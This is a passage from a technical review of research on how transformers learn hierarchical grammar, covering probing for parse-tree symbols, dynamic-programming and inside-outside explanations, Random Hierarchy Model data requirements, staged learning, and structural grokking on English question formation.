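DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT and, like BERT, learns by filling in masked tokens. It did better than the GPT models at levels 5 and 4 but much worse near the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model can usually fill in a missing token by matching patterns in the nearest 20 or so tokens, so the training task rarely requires it to identify the large phrases.

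They conclude that encoders struggle with deep structure, but depth can't be the whole explanation. The grammar cfg3h is also seven levels deep, and there DeBERTa's probes reached at least 99.7% at every level, matching or beating those of the GPT models. DeBERTa fell behind only on cfg3g and cfg3f, which have more rules per symbol. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mezard and colleagues also report that encoders trained on masked tokens can approximate the exact inference algorithm on tree-structured data, though their trees all had the same shape, so the model didn't have to work out where phrases begin and end. Encoders are evidently capable of this kind of computation, and DeBERTa's failure on the hardest cfg3 grammars probably has more to do with the masked-token task, or with how long and how well the model trained on it.

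### Why the last token of a phrase matters

To find where the GPT models hold the information, Allen-Zhu and Li restricted the probe for position i to the hidden state at i, or to the hidden states at i and its two neighbours. At the last token of a phrase, the restricted probe identified the phrase's symbol accurately.

The last token of a phrase is the natural place for its symbol because it is the first position from which a decoder can attend to the whole phrase. In 3 3 1 1 2, the symbol 8 for the opening phrase 3 3 1 can't be determined before the third token. Sometimes it can't be determined even then, since 3 3 1 also opens the string 3 3 1 2, where no phrase ends at the third token, so the probe may need to read one token further.

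DeBERTa's hidden states did not hold the symbols of large phrases at the positions where those phrases end. An encoder does not need to store them there, because every position can attend to the entire string.

For a decoder, this arrangement matches the dynamic programming table fairly well. The entry DP(i, j, a) would be stored at position j, where the probe can read the symbol a. The model doesn't need to store the starting point i separately if it can find where the previous phrase on the same level ended.

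### Attention between phrase ends

The recurrence also needs a way to combine two stored phrases, which a transformer does through attention. This is hard to detect because attention depends heavily on distance. Allen-Zhu and Li found that some heads attended more to nearby tokens and others to more distant ones, even in the model with absolute positions. A head that simply attends more to nearby tokens will also seem to single out the nearest phrase end.

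They therefore subtracted the effect of distance. Let A(j→i) be the weight that a head at position j puts on position i, and let Ā(p) be that head's average weight over all pairs of tokens that are p positions apart. The remainder is:

B(j→i) = A(j→i) − Ā(j − i)

Suppose an attention head gives tokens ten places back an average weight of 0.02, but gives one of them 0.09. Distance cannot explain the extra 0.07.

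Averaged over many strings, the remainders were largest for attention to tokens at the end of a phrase and dropped sharply one token to either side. They were larger still when the attending token was also at a phrase end. Among these pairs, the remainders were highest for adjacent phrase ends and declined as the number of phrases between them increased. Different layers and heads specialised in different levels of the grammar.

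In the example 3 3 1 1 2, the phrase 1 2 ends at position 5, so its symbol, 8, should be readable there. The phrase 3 3 1 is also an 8 and ends at position 3, so positions 3 and 5 are adjacent phrase ends on the same level. If a head at position 5 attends to position 3, it brings both symbols into one hidden state. A feed-forward layer can then apply the rule 11 → 8 8 and store the 11 at position 5. Repeating this in later layers would build larger phrases. Predicting the next token requires another recurrence, over which symbols may follow the text so far. This recurrence corresponds to the outside pass in the inside-outside algorithm and also requires attention to an adjacent phrase end, but on a different level.

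### Does the model run the algorithm?

Allen-Zhu and Li call this strong evidence that the models largely mimic dynamic programming. They don't try to identify which version the models use, because a program can fill in the same table in astronomically many orders. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to refute. A model that predicts the next token almost perfectly must carry most of the information in the parse tree in some form, whatever method it uses, so the probes' success is partly a consequence of good predictions.

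Allen-Zhu and Li probed only for symbols in the true tree. Dynamic programming would also record candidates that are missing from the final tree, such as the possibility at position 4 that 3 1 1 is an 8. If probes could find these candidates too, and showed them disappearing as later tokens ruled them out, that would be much better evidence for dynamic programming in particular.

All of the evidence from probes and attention is correlational. Allen-Zhu and Li did not report changing a hidden state or blocking a head in a trained model to see how its output changed. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, describes their study as a "post-mortem" of fully trained models that explains little about how the models learned the grammar or how they divide the work among layers. Parley's own study, on a smaller grammar,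 also relies on probes.

The paper's closest thing to a causal test was to remove content-dependent attention before training. A uniform model can't pay extra attention to phrase ends. Yet probes read the tree from its hidden states as accurately as from the rotary model's, and it predicted cfg3f better than the original GPT-2 did. Extra attention to phrase ends is therefore not necessary for learning these grammars, though it does seem to help. When the relative model's attention was restricted to position only, its KL divergence on cfg3f about doubled, from 0.00043 to 0.00093.

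Nandakumar and colleagues built transformers by hand that compute the DP recurrence layer by layer. Attention heads gather information from the parts of a phrase to work out the symbol for the whole, which they note agrees with the attention patterns Allen-Zhu and Li observed. This construction shows that a transformer can carry out the recurrence, but not whether a trained one does.

Interventions could test the proposed mechanism directly. A researcher could replace the hidden state at the end of an 8 with one from the end of a 9 and check whether the model's later predictions change to suit a 9. They could also block attention from position 5 to position 3 in the example and see whether the probe for symbol 11 fails.

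*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) applied similar tests to a two-layer model of bracket strings. Its experiments removed the directions from which probes could read depth and distance, with random directions as a control, and separately cut attention to the last unmatched opening bracket. Copying one layer's attention output from a clean run into a corrupted one completely restored the correct answer, which located the computation in that layer. The information that probes could decode differed from the information the model used, and the two may also differ in the much larger cfg3 models.

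The design of the grammars also makes the results tidier. Every token lies exactly six rules below the root and no symbol appears on two levels, so each token has one definite symbol above it at each level, and a layer or head can specialise in one level. In natural language, by contrast, a clause can contain another clause of the same kind at any depth. Allen-Zhu and Li say they chose a layered design to get the cleanest results.

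They also trained models on 15 less regular grammars from three families, in which a rule may replace a symbol with a single other symbol, so branches differ in length. The models learned these grammars nearly perfectly. In two of the families, many strings had more than one valid tree, so a probe had no single correct label. For the third, cfg9, the researchers kept generating grammars until the strings they checked had unique trees. Probes worked there too, which is some evidence that the findings don't depend on branches having equal length.

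Each experiment used a single training run. Equally good bracket models can have very different attention maps, so the average pattern in one network may not reappear in another. Models of English also have less need for dynamic programming if a transformer with 135,000 parameters can learn a treebank grammar. The study does show that next-token prediction alone can teach a transformer a highly ambiguous grammar with seven levels, and that the tree can be read from the trained network. Dynamic programming is a plausible but so far untested explanation of how the network computes the tree.

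### Training on damaged strings

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the model on inputs that contain mistakes. They took the first 50 tokens of valid strings and replaced each token, with a probability of 15%, with a random one. A third of these replacements match the original token, so about five tokens per prefix change. The model then continued the damaged prefix, and they counted the continuation as correct if it completed the original prefix to a valid string.

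Models trained only on valid strings managed this about 30% of the time. The researchers then added errors to the training data in three different ways:

| Errors in the training strings | Accuracy on damaged prefixes |
|---|---|
| Each token replaced at random with probability 15% | about 79% |
| Each level-6 symbol replaced at random with probability 10% | about 82% |
| Each level-6 symbol exchanged for a fixed substitute with probability 5% | about 60% |

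The models became about as robust when one in ten training strings contained errors as when all of them did.

The accuracies in the table depend on how the model chooses its tokens. At temperature 1, it samples each token with the probability it has computed. At a lower temperature τ, it raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results, which favours the most likely token. The models achieved high accuracy on damaged prefixes only at low temperatures. At temperature 1, they made new errors every time they continued a damaged prefix, but mostly continued valid prefixes correctly. When they started without a prefix, they produced faulty strings in about the same proportion as the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a "mode switch" between writing correctly and writing with mistakes.

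Ordinary next-token prediction is enough to explain the switch. If a tenth of the training strings contain errors throughout, a prefix with errors almost certainly comes from that tenth, so the most accurate prediction is that more errors will follow. With 15% of tokens replaced at random, a position where the grammar allows only one token will have that token 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. A model that samples at these rates has less than one chance in a billion of making no mistakes at 200 such positions. At a temperature of 0.1, the 18-to-1 odds favoring the right token over each alternative become 18¹⁰ to 1, and errors almost disappear. The model has learned which continuation is correct, and at temperature 1 it also reproduces the error rate of its training data.

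Based on these results, Allen-Zhu and Li recommend including some low-quality text in pretraining. They also say that models trained on natural text, such as Llama and GPT-3, tend to answer ungrammatical prompts with ungrammatical text at high temperatures, though they give no measurements. Web text already contains plenty of mistakes, so the experiment explains this behaviour better than it supports adding more errors to the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model may need further instruction fine-tuning to write correctly at any temperature, whatever the prompt.

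## The order in which a grammar is learned, and how much data it takes

The cfg3 experiments don't show which parts of a grammar a model learns first, or how many strings it needs. A group of physicists has studied both questions using grammars simple enough to let the group calculate the answers in advance and check them against training runs.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of grammars called the Random Hierarchy Model. As in cfg3, the symbols lie on separate levels, with v symbols on each level. Each symbol has m equally likely rules, and each rule replaces it with s symbols from the next level down. After L rounds of replacement, every string has the same length, d = s^L, and the same tree shape.

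The generator picks the rules at random, except that two different symbols can never produce the same sequence. Anyone who knows the rules can therefore work out the whole tree from the tokens, without the ambiguity that makes cfg3 difficult. The randomness makes the mathematics manageable because researchers can average a quantity over all grammars with the same v, m, s and L, and a single grammar usually comes close to that average.

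Here is a very small grammar of this kind, with three symbols per level, two rules per symbol and strings of four tokens:

| Symbol | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
| A | 1 1, or 2 3 |
| B | 1 2, or 3 3 |
| C | 2 1, or 3 2 |

The level above these has three root symbols with two rules each. Together they produce the pairs A A, A B, B B, B C, C C and C A, all equally likely. The language contains 24 of the 81 possible four-token strings.

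### How a learner can find the phrases

The pairs 1 1 and 2 3 look nothing alike, but both are an A. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues call such sequences synonyms. A learner that sees only strings can still discover them by counting which token comes last:

| First two tokens | Last token is 1 | Last token is 2 | Last token is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 or 2 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 2 or 3 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
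| 2 1 or 3 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The six pairs fall into three groups, one for each symbol. This works because the grammar is context-free, so the rest of the string depends on the symbol above a phrase, not on which tokens that symbol produced. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to explain how a learner could build the tree from the bottom up. The learner groups sequences that have the same correlations with the last token, treats each group as one symbol, and repeats the process on the shorter string.

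The correlation between two tokens is the difference between how often they occur together and how often they would do so by chance:

C(μ, ν) = P(X_i = μ, X_j = ν) − P(X_i = μ) P(X_j = ν)

The connection between two tokens gets weaker as they get further apart in the tree. In the small grammar, the third token belongs to the same phrase as the fourth and rules out one of its three possible values. For example, only 1 or 2 can follow a 1. The first token has a much smaller effect, changing the probability of each possible fourth token from 1/3 to either 1/4 or 3/8. Three random choices separate the first token from the fourth, one at the root and one in each phrase, and averaging over them removes most of the connection.

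A model that ignores the context has a loss of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, on the last token of this grammar. If it uses the third token, its loss falls to one bit. If it also identifies the first phrase as an A, a B or a C, its loss falls to half a bit. If a model learned one level at a time, its loss would therefore drop twice, with a plateau in between.

### How many strings each level takes

In a finite sample, random error can hide a weak correlation. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, calculated when the correlation becomes visible. Suppose that the lowest symbol above both tokens lies k levels up. The typical size of their correlation is about

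√[(1 − f) / (v³ m^(2k−1))],

where f = m/v^(s−1) is the fraction of all possible sequences that the rules use. With P strings, the typical error is 1/√(v²P). The correlation is larger than the error once P exceeds

P_k ≈ v m^(2k−1) / (1 − f).

This is the number of ways the generator can produce the two tokens, multiplied by 1/(1 − f). The generator has v choices for the shared symbol, m for that symbol's rule, and m² for each level below, where it chooses a rule on both branches. If f = 1, every possible string belongs to the language and the tokens are independent, so there is nothing to learn.

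Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers to predict the last token of strings from a grammar with v = 32, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3. For this grammar, their formulas give:

| Levels up to the shared symbol | Context tokens the model can use | Average number of possible last tokens | Training strings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 32 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 8.7 | about 340 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.1 | about 22,000 |
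| 3 | 7 | 1.7 | about 1.4 million |

The transformers' loss fell in steps as the training set grew, at around the predicted sizes. When Cagnetta and Wyart shortened the context window, the loss stopped falling at the corresponding step, which confirms that each drop came from using more of the context.

The whole language contains 32 × 8⁷ strings, or about 67 million, so the last step needs about 2% of them. This fraction shrinks quickly with depth. A fourth level would raise the requirement to about 89 million strings, out of about 10¹⁵ in the language.

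The 2023 study used a different task and different networks. Convolutional and fully connected networks received a string and had to name its root symbol, and the training data supplied the right answer. Deep networks needed about

P* ≈ n_c m^L

strings, where n_c is the number of root symbols. With n_c = v = m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, that is 4,096 strings out of 16.8 million. Networks with only two layers needed a number proportional to the size of the entire language.

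On this task, the deep networks learned all levels together. Of the sequences a network has to group, those made of tokens are furthest from the root and correlate most weakly with it, so a network with enough data to group them has more than enough to group the symbols at higher levels.

The architecture also affects how much data a network needs. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns about one pair of neighbouring tokens applies to every other pair. According to Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, such a network needs only about v m^(k+1)/(1 − f) strings from the second level up. For the third level of the grammar in the table, that would be about 175,000 strings instead of 1.4 million. The difference appeared in their experiments, where the transformers had attention layers but no feed-forward layers. Networks with the same local connections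 as the convolutional ones, but separate weights at each position, fell behind from the third step on. This suggests that the advantage of convolutional networks comes from sharing weights.

The 2025 study also tested whether a network groups synonyms, which the steps in the loss don't prove. At many points during training, it measured how much two kinds of change to the input strings affected the transformer's last-layer hidden states. One replaced a symbol in the tree with a random one, along with everything below it. The other kept the symbol and picked a new rule for it, so that only the tokens below changed. Early in training, the hidden states depended almost entirely on the token just before the last. They later became sensitive to symbols one level up, then two levels up, and so on. After each transition, a new rule again made little difference, while a new symbol still did. The hidden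 states had come to represent the symbol, largely regardless of which rule the generator had used to expand it.

These results depend on the correlations that random rules leave in the data. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) point out in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* that learning becomes virtually impossible for long strings if the rules are chosen to make these correlations vanish. The formulas therefore describe typical grammars of this kind, and a particular grammar could be much harder to learn.

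The theory predicts that even on natural text, which doesn't come with a known tree, a model with a short context window will stop improving once its training set reaches a certain size. Researchers can estimate that size from the correlations between tokens in the text. Cagnetta and Wyart report that the prediction was correct for Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles. The result supports the link between the amount of data and the length of context a model can use. It is weaker evidence about grammar, because correlations in English also fade with distance for other reasons, such as a change of topic.

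### When phrases vary in length

In the original model, a learner doesn't have to find where each phrase begins and ends. Parley and colleagues removed this simplification by giving each symbol some rules that produce two symbols and some that produce three. The strings then have between 2^L and 3^L tokens, and the number of possible trees grows exponentially with string length.

As in cfg3, mixing the two kinds of rule creates local ambiguity, because a b c may be one phrase, or a b may be a phrase by itself. Readers of English have the same problem when a sentence begins "The complex houses", because "houses" may be the verb. A string can also be globally ambiguous, with several complete trees that have different roots. Global ambiguity remains rare as long as the rules use a small enough fraction of the possible pairs and triples.

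Parley and colleagues devised an algorithm that learns such a grammar from strings labelled with their root symbols. It groups neighbouring pairs and triples by their correlation with the root, turns the groups into rules, uses the rules to find the symbols one level up, and repeats the process on those symbols. The number of strings it needs grows as a power of the vocabulary size and the number of rules. The researchers report that the amount of data convolutional networks and transformers needed matched the prediction. But the root labels make the task easier than language modelling, where the model gets only the text.

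### The inside and outside passes

Parley then trained GPT-2-style models on unlabeled strings of this kind to predict the last token from all the earlier ones. The exact method for this is the inside-outside algorithm, which makes two passes over the tree.

The inside pass is the dynamic programming of the cfg3 section with probabilities instead of ones and zeros. It works upwards from the tokens and computes, for every span and every symbol z,

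M(span, z) = P(tokens inside the span, given that z produced them).

The outside pass works down from the root and computes

O(span, z) = P(all tokens outside the span, and z above the span).

The missing last token is a span of one position. Dividing each candidate's outside value by the sum over all candidates gives the exact prediction.

For the unfinished string 1 1 2 from the small grammar above, the inside pass finds that 1 1 must be an A. The second phrase begins with 2, so it could be an A (2 3) or a C (2 1). The outside pass eliminates the C because the root rules allow only an A or a B after an A, so the missing token is 3. When phrases vary in length, the inside pass also finds phrases that aren't really there, and the outside pass gives them little or no weight if they don't fit into a complete tree.

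### Four stages of training

Parley's grammar had three levels of rules, with v = 8 and f = 1/4, so each symbol had two binary rules and 16 ternary rules. The grammar allows 1,872 tree shapes. In training, each symbol was equally likely to branch into two or three, but Parley tested the models only on 27-token strings, in which every symbol branches into three. There are about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ such strings, and the models had seen about 33,000 of them by the last checkpoint. To predict the last token well, the models had to apply rules learned mostly from other tree shapes.

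The loss fell from one plateau to the next, and the first two plateaus are easy to calculate. Parley uses natural logarithms, so guessing among eight tokens gives a loss of ln 8, or 2.08. Suppose that the model looks only at the last two tokens of context, a and b. On average, vf = 2 tokens can complete a ternary phrase that begins with a b, and another two can complete a binary phrase that begins with b. The model can't tell which kind of phrase it is dealing with, so it has about four candidates, minus some overlap. The predicted loss is

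ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2 = ln 2 + 0.75 ln 2 ≈ 1.21.

Once the model knows that the last phrase has three tokens, only the ternary candidates remain, and the loss falls to

ln(vf) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Both formulas assume that vf is large, and here it is only 2. If the number of candidates varies from one context to another, as it does in a real grammar, Parley's fuller equations give about 1.31 and 0.91. The model still has two plateaus, but they are closer together than the simple formulas suggest.

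To get from the first plateau to the second, the model has to recognise the phrase just before the last one. Three tokens fairly often match a ternary rule by chance, but two chance matches in a row at the end of a string are unlikely. So if the last six tokens split into two valid triples, the last phrase almost certainly has three tokens. The two later plateaus match the losses of an inside-outside algorithm given the lowest two levels of rules and one given all three, respectively.

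Parley trained linear probes at four checkpoints, one for each stage, to find when three symbols became readable. Each probe used the hidden state at the last token of the symbol's phrase, where the cfg3 models also held such information.

| Stage | Training steps | What the model can use | Symbol it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | the last two tokens of context | none of the three |
| 1b | 16,384 | the same tokens, plus the length of the last phrase | the phrase before the last, tokens 22–24 |
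| 2 | 262,144 | the lowest two levels of rules | the phrase before that, tokens 19–21 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | all three levels | the large phrase at the start, tokens 1–9 |

Each symbol became readable at the stage that required it. The earlier checkpoints are a control, because the same kind of probe on the same architecture could not yet read the deeper symbols well. This comparison is better evidence than a single probe result on a finished model.

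### What the layers do

In models with 6 and 12 layers, the most abstract symbol, the one for tokens 1–9, became readable at about the middle layer. Parley also trained probes to predict the last token from the final position's hidden state after each layer, which amounts to cutting off the remaining layers and fitting a new output. Early in training, the predictions stopped improving after the first few layers. By the last stage, they kept improving throughout the second half of the network. Parley interprets this to mean that the first half carries out the inside pass and the second half the outside pass.

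Models trained only on strings where every symbol branches into three worked more simply. With three layers, they reached the best possible loss for stage 1 after the first layer, for stage 2 after the second and for stage 3 after the third. It is therefore risky to generalise from studies that use a single tree shape. Parley notes this limitation in the study by Garnier-Brun and colleagues and in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026), which examined hidden symbols across the layers.

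When the tree shape varied, a three-layer model never fully reached the final plateau, even though Parley widened it to about as many parameters as the six-layer model, tried various optimizer settings, and trained it for about ten million steps. Parley conjectures that four layers are the minimum, but this isn't proven, because suitable weights for three layers might exist that training didn't find. Six layers trained better and more reliably than four, and 12 did no better than six.

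The evidence for the two passes is also incomplete, because it comes from probes without interventions. All the models learned the same grammar and trained only on predicting the last token. An ordinary language model has to predict a token at every position, so its hidden state at token 9 would also have to help predict token 10, which might change what each layer computes.

Parley notes a similarity to large language models, whose early layers tend to hold local information and later layers more abstract information. The match is loose, and many kinds of computation could produce it. Parley leaves open how varied the trees must be before a network develops two distinct halves, and suggests the answer may help explain structural grokking, in which a transformer switches to a tree-based rule late in training.

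### Learning the parts in parallel

Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, found a different pattern. They divided grammars into subgrammars, each consisting of a nonterminal and all the rules needed to expand it, such as the rules for noun phrases in a grammar of English. They proved that a model's KL divergence, its extra loss compared with perfect predictions, is a sum of contributions from the subgrammars. Each contribution averages the model's error over the contexts where that subgrammar occurs.

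When a symbol can contain itself, the errors add up. Take the rules S → x, with probability p, and S → (S and S), with probability 1 − p. Each S produces 2(1 − p) further copies of itself on average, so a string contains 1/(2p − 1) of them in total. If the model makes the same average error C on each, its KL divergence is

C / (2p − 1).

This is 2C when p = 0.75 and 10C when p = 0.55. At p = 0.5 or below, the expected length of a string is infinite.

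When Schulz and colleagues trained small transformers, the loss fell on all subgrammars in parallel, even when these were nested several levels deep. A sum like this doesn't guarantee that result, since a model could finish learning one subgrammar before it started on the next. They contrast this parallel learning with children, who master simple structures first. They also proved that learning must be parallel if a training update that improves the model's performance on one subgrammar never worsens it on another. They believe their models satisfy this condition but didn't test it.

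Schulz and colleagues also tried training on one subgrammar before the full grammar. This lowered the final loss of tiny two-layer models, but not of four-layer models. It had a more consistent effect on the models' internal representations. The researchers trained models from 30 random starting points and measured how similar their representations were on a scale from 0 to 1. In two-layer models, 20 epochs of subgrammar training (an epoch is one pass through the data) raised the average similarity of the attention layers from 0.249 to 0.303. The models also retained what they had learned about the subgrammar, whether it appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the full strings.

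Deep recursion remained difficult. Schulz and colleagues trained a small transformer on nested brackets until its loss was very low. Its error stayed low when they lengthened the input with complete bracket groups, but grew as they added more unclosed brackets. The correct next-token probabilities were the same in every test. The training data contained few deeply nested strings, so errors on them barely affected the loss. Schulz and colleagues conjecture that a different set of weights would handle much deeper nesting, but that gradient descent doesn't find it. That would fit the bracket constructions described earlier, but the experiment doesn't show whether training failed or the model was too small.

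### When learning happens in stages

Parley's models learned one level at a time, while those of Schulz and colleagues learned all the parts of the grammar at once. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Parley tracked the model's prediction of a single token and how much of the context it used. Schulz and colleagues divided the loss on whole strings according to which part of the grammar had produced each stretch. A model of English could improve on noun phrases and verb phrases at the same time while learning, within each, to use nearby words before distant ones. Averaging the loss over many positions would also blur any steps in the learning.

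The training task can affect the order in which networks learn a grammar's levels, even when the grammar stays the same. With the Random Hierarchy Model, transformers trained to predict the last token learned the levels in order, while the networks trained to identify the root learned them together.

The number of rules matters too, as Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, showed. They used the Random Language Model, in which each symbol can produce any pair of symbols but some pairs are much more likely than others. The probability that a produces the pair b c is proportional to

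e^(βE_abc),

where the generator draws each number E_abc once from a normal distribution with variance ln V, and V is the number of symbols. When β is small, many rules have a substantial probability, and the grammar is dense. Above β = 2, each symbol uses only a handful of rules, and the grammar is sparse.

The strings had four tokens and the same tree shape as the small grammar above, and two-layer transformers had to predict the last token. These are the exponents that the researchers fitted to the number of training steps:

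| Grammar | Using the neighbouring token | Using the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (β = 1.2) | V^1.00 | V^3.04 |
| Intermediate (β = 2) | V^0.73 | V^2.06 |
| Sparse (β = 6) | V^0.44, in a single stage | V^0.44, in a single stage |

In the dense grammar, doubling V roughly doubles the time for the first stage and multiplies the time for the second by eight, so the plateau between them gets longer. In the sparse grammar, the loss fell to its minimum in a single drop. Relative to the first drop, distant tokens could reduce the loss by more in the sparse grammar than in the dense one, so a lack of useful information in them doesn't explain the single drop.

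Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta explain the exponents 1 and 1/2 with a simple model, a table that holds one adjustable number for each pair of tokens. The optimizer they used, Adam, scales each update by how noisy its gradient is. In a sparse grammar, an entry in the table gets a useful signal only when its first token appears, in about one string in V. That shrinks the signal by a factor of V but the noise only by √V, so learning takes a number of steps proportional to √V. In a dense grammar, the signal comes from the weak correlation between the two tokens. A weaker correlation gives a weaker signal, but it also means that the entry has less far to move. These effects cancel, so the learning time is proportional to V.

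For sparse grammars, this calculation assumes smaller batches of data than the transformers used, so Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta treat it only as a rough guide to how the transformers behave. They have not derived the exponent of 3 in the second stage. It remains open whether that stage depends on correlations emerging from noise, as in Cagnetta and Wyart's theory.

A second layer helped only when learning happened in stages. At β = 6, one-layer and two-layer transformers learned equally well. At β = 2, they did equally well at first, but the one-layer models then stalled before reaching the minimum loss.

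The formula for P_k also implies that stages should merge when there are few rules. Each new level needs m² times as much data as the last, where m is the number of rules per symbol. That factor is 64 with eight rules but only 4 with two. The grammars that Schulz and colleagues used were tiny, so any stages may have been too close together to see. One could test this directly by adding rules to those grammars and checking whether the loss then falls for the inner nested parts before the outer ones.

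## English questions and verb agreement: choosing the tree rule over the word-order rule

A rule about word order sometimes fits the same sentences as a rule about the parse tree, so a model can do well in training with either. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) uses two tasks to test which rule a network learns. The training examples fit both rules, but the test examples fit only the tree rule.

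### Two rules for the same sentences

English forms a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "does" or "don't", to the front of the sentence. Here are three sentences and the questions that each rule produces:

| Sentence | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main clause's auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| the zebra does chuckle | does the zebra chuckle? | does the zebra chuckle? |
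| my yak does see the newts that do fly | does my yak see the newts that do fly? | does my yak see the newts that do fly? |
| your zebras that don't dance do chuckle | don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? | do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? |

In the tree of the last sentence, "do chuckle" is the main verb phrase, and the relative clause "that don't dance" is part of the subject. So "don't" comes before "do" in the word order but lies deeper in the tree. English speakers form the question by moving "do".

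A marker at the end of each input indicates whether the model should copy the sentence or turn it into a question. The training set has 50,000 examples of each task. The training questions never have a relative clause on the subject, but the copied sentences do, so the model has seen such sentences before the test. The score is the percentage of test questions that begin with the right auxiliary. Most models nearly always began the question with one of the sentence's two auxiliaries, so a score near 0% means that a model follows the word-order rule.

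In the second test, the model changes a sentence from the past tense to the present. "Swam" is the same for one animal or several, so the model has to work out whether to write "swims" or "swim":

| Past tense | Agree with the nearest noun | Agree with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| my zebra by the yak swam | my zebra by the yak swims | my zebra by the yak swims |
| my zebra by the yaks swam | my zebra by the yaks swim | my zebra by the yaks swims |

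Only the first kind of example appears in training. In the second, the nearest noun is "yaks", but the subject is "my zebra".

The question test comes from Noam Chomsky's argument that children must have an innate preference for rules based on hierarchy, because they all learn the right rule despite rarely hearing sentences that rule out moving the first auxiliary. McCoy and colleagues looked for such a preference in recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. One design got 78% of the test questions right but 0% of the tense examples. Only a network whose computations followed the correct parse tree of each sentence did well on both, with 99% and 94%. When the researchers gave it incorrect trees, its scores fell to 5% and 7%. They concluded that a humanlike preference for hierarchy may require building syntactic structure into the network.

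### Training long after the model seems finished

In early experiments, transformers also followed the word-order rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, showed that these experiments had stopped training too soon. Researchers usually end training when accuracy stops improving on new sentences of the same types as the training data. At that point, the average score was below 40% on the test questions and below 50% on the tense examples. Murty and colleagues kept training for 300,000 steps, and the averages rose to somewhat under 90% and 80% respectively. They call this structural grokking, after "grokking", a network's sudden success on new arithmetic problems long after it has memorised the training examples.

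In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) repeated the question experiment and tracked accuracy during training. By about step 6,000, part of the network could handle the familiar sentence types perfectly, but at step 9,000 the whole network scored only 5% on the test questions. One model had reached 30% by step 15,000, and the average after 300,000 steps was roughly 75%.

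The delay only partly explains the earlier failures. Murty and colleagues trained models with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, ten times each, and counted how many runs ever passed 80%. Most runs succeeded at a middle depth, while very shallow and very deep models succeeded rarely or never. The earlier studies had used models with either one to three layers or twelve layers.

To find out what distinguishes the best depth, Murty and colleagues measured how closely a tree-shaped computation could approximate what each transformer does with a sentence. The approximation was closest for models of the best depth. Weights grew larger and attention grew sparser during training at every depth, and neither measure separated successful models from unsuccessful ones.

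This is a correlation across three depths on two tasks, so it doesn't show that tree-like computation causes the success. The method also recovers the tree that fits each model's computation best, and these trees came close to the correct parse even in models that failed the test. A model can evidently process a sentence in roughly the right phrases and still move the wrong auxiliary.

### Why the training objective matters

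Murty and colleagues had also trained their model as a language model, to predict every token, including those of the input sentence. Earlier studies trained networks to produce only the output, given the input sentence. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, including German questions and passive sentences. Only language modelling led to high test scores on all five.

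A recurrent network also learned the tree rule for English questions when trained as a language model but not when trained to produce only the output. Networks other than transformers can therefore acquire a preference for the tree rule, and they don't need a built-in tree to do so, at least for questions.

A likely reason is that predicting a sentence requires much more grammar than copying one. After "the newts that don't fly", a language model has to predict "do" rather than "does", which means connecting the verb to "newts" across the relative clause. If the loss covers only the copy, the model can copy the verb from the input. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in one setting a 12-layer transformer that predicted only the output, from left to right, learned the tree rule for questions in three out of five runs.

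### Both rules in one network

The slow rise in test scores suggests that a network might contain both rules for a while. Ahuja and colleagues looked for them by pruning. They attached an adjustable gate to each of the network's 48 attention heads, froze all the other weights, and trained the gates until each was fully open or fully closed. They did this with three different goals for the model that scored 30% at step 15,000:

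| Goal in choosing the heads | Test score of the remaining heads |
|---|---|
| Do well on the training data | 23% |
| Do well on 100 test questions | 100% |
| Do well on the training data and badly on 100 test questions | 0% |

The heads left by the last method still handled the familiar sentence types perfectly, so they behaved exactly as the word-order rule predicts. Ahuja and colleagues found both subnetworks in most of the later checkpoints, even as the whole network moved towards the tree rule.

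The pruning itself might have created these rules, since Ahuja and colleagues used test questions to choose among about 280 trillion possible selections of the 48 heads. Their first control, pruning untrained networks, produced neither rule, but untrained networks contain little that could be useful for either. A better control was a network trained with 10,000 extra examples that fit only the tree rule. It learned the rule within a few thousand steps, and they could not extract the word-order rule from it, even after trying 128 settings of the pruning method. They also couldn't find the tree rule when the extra examples fit only the word-order rule.

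However, the explanation doesn't cover every network. In models with one attention head per layer, pruning found neither rule on average, although the whole network scored about 70%.

### Which sentences decide

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the model and training objective fixed and changed the data. They distinguish right-branching sentences, in which any extra clause comes at the end, from centre-embedded ones, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle."

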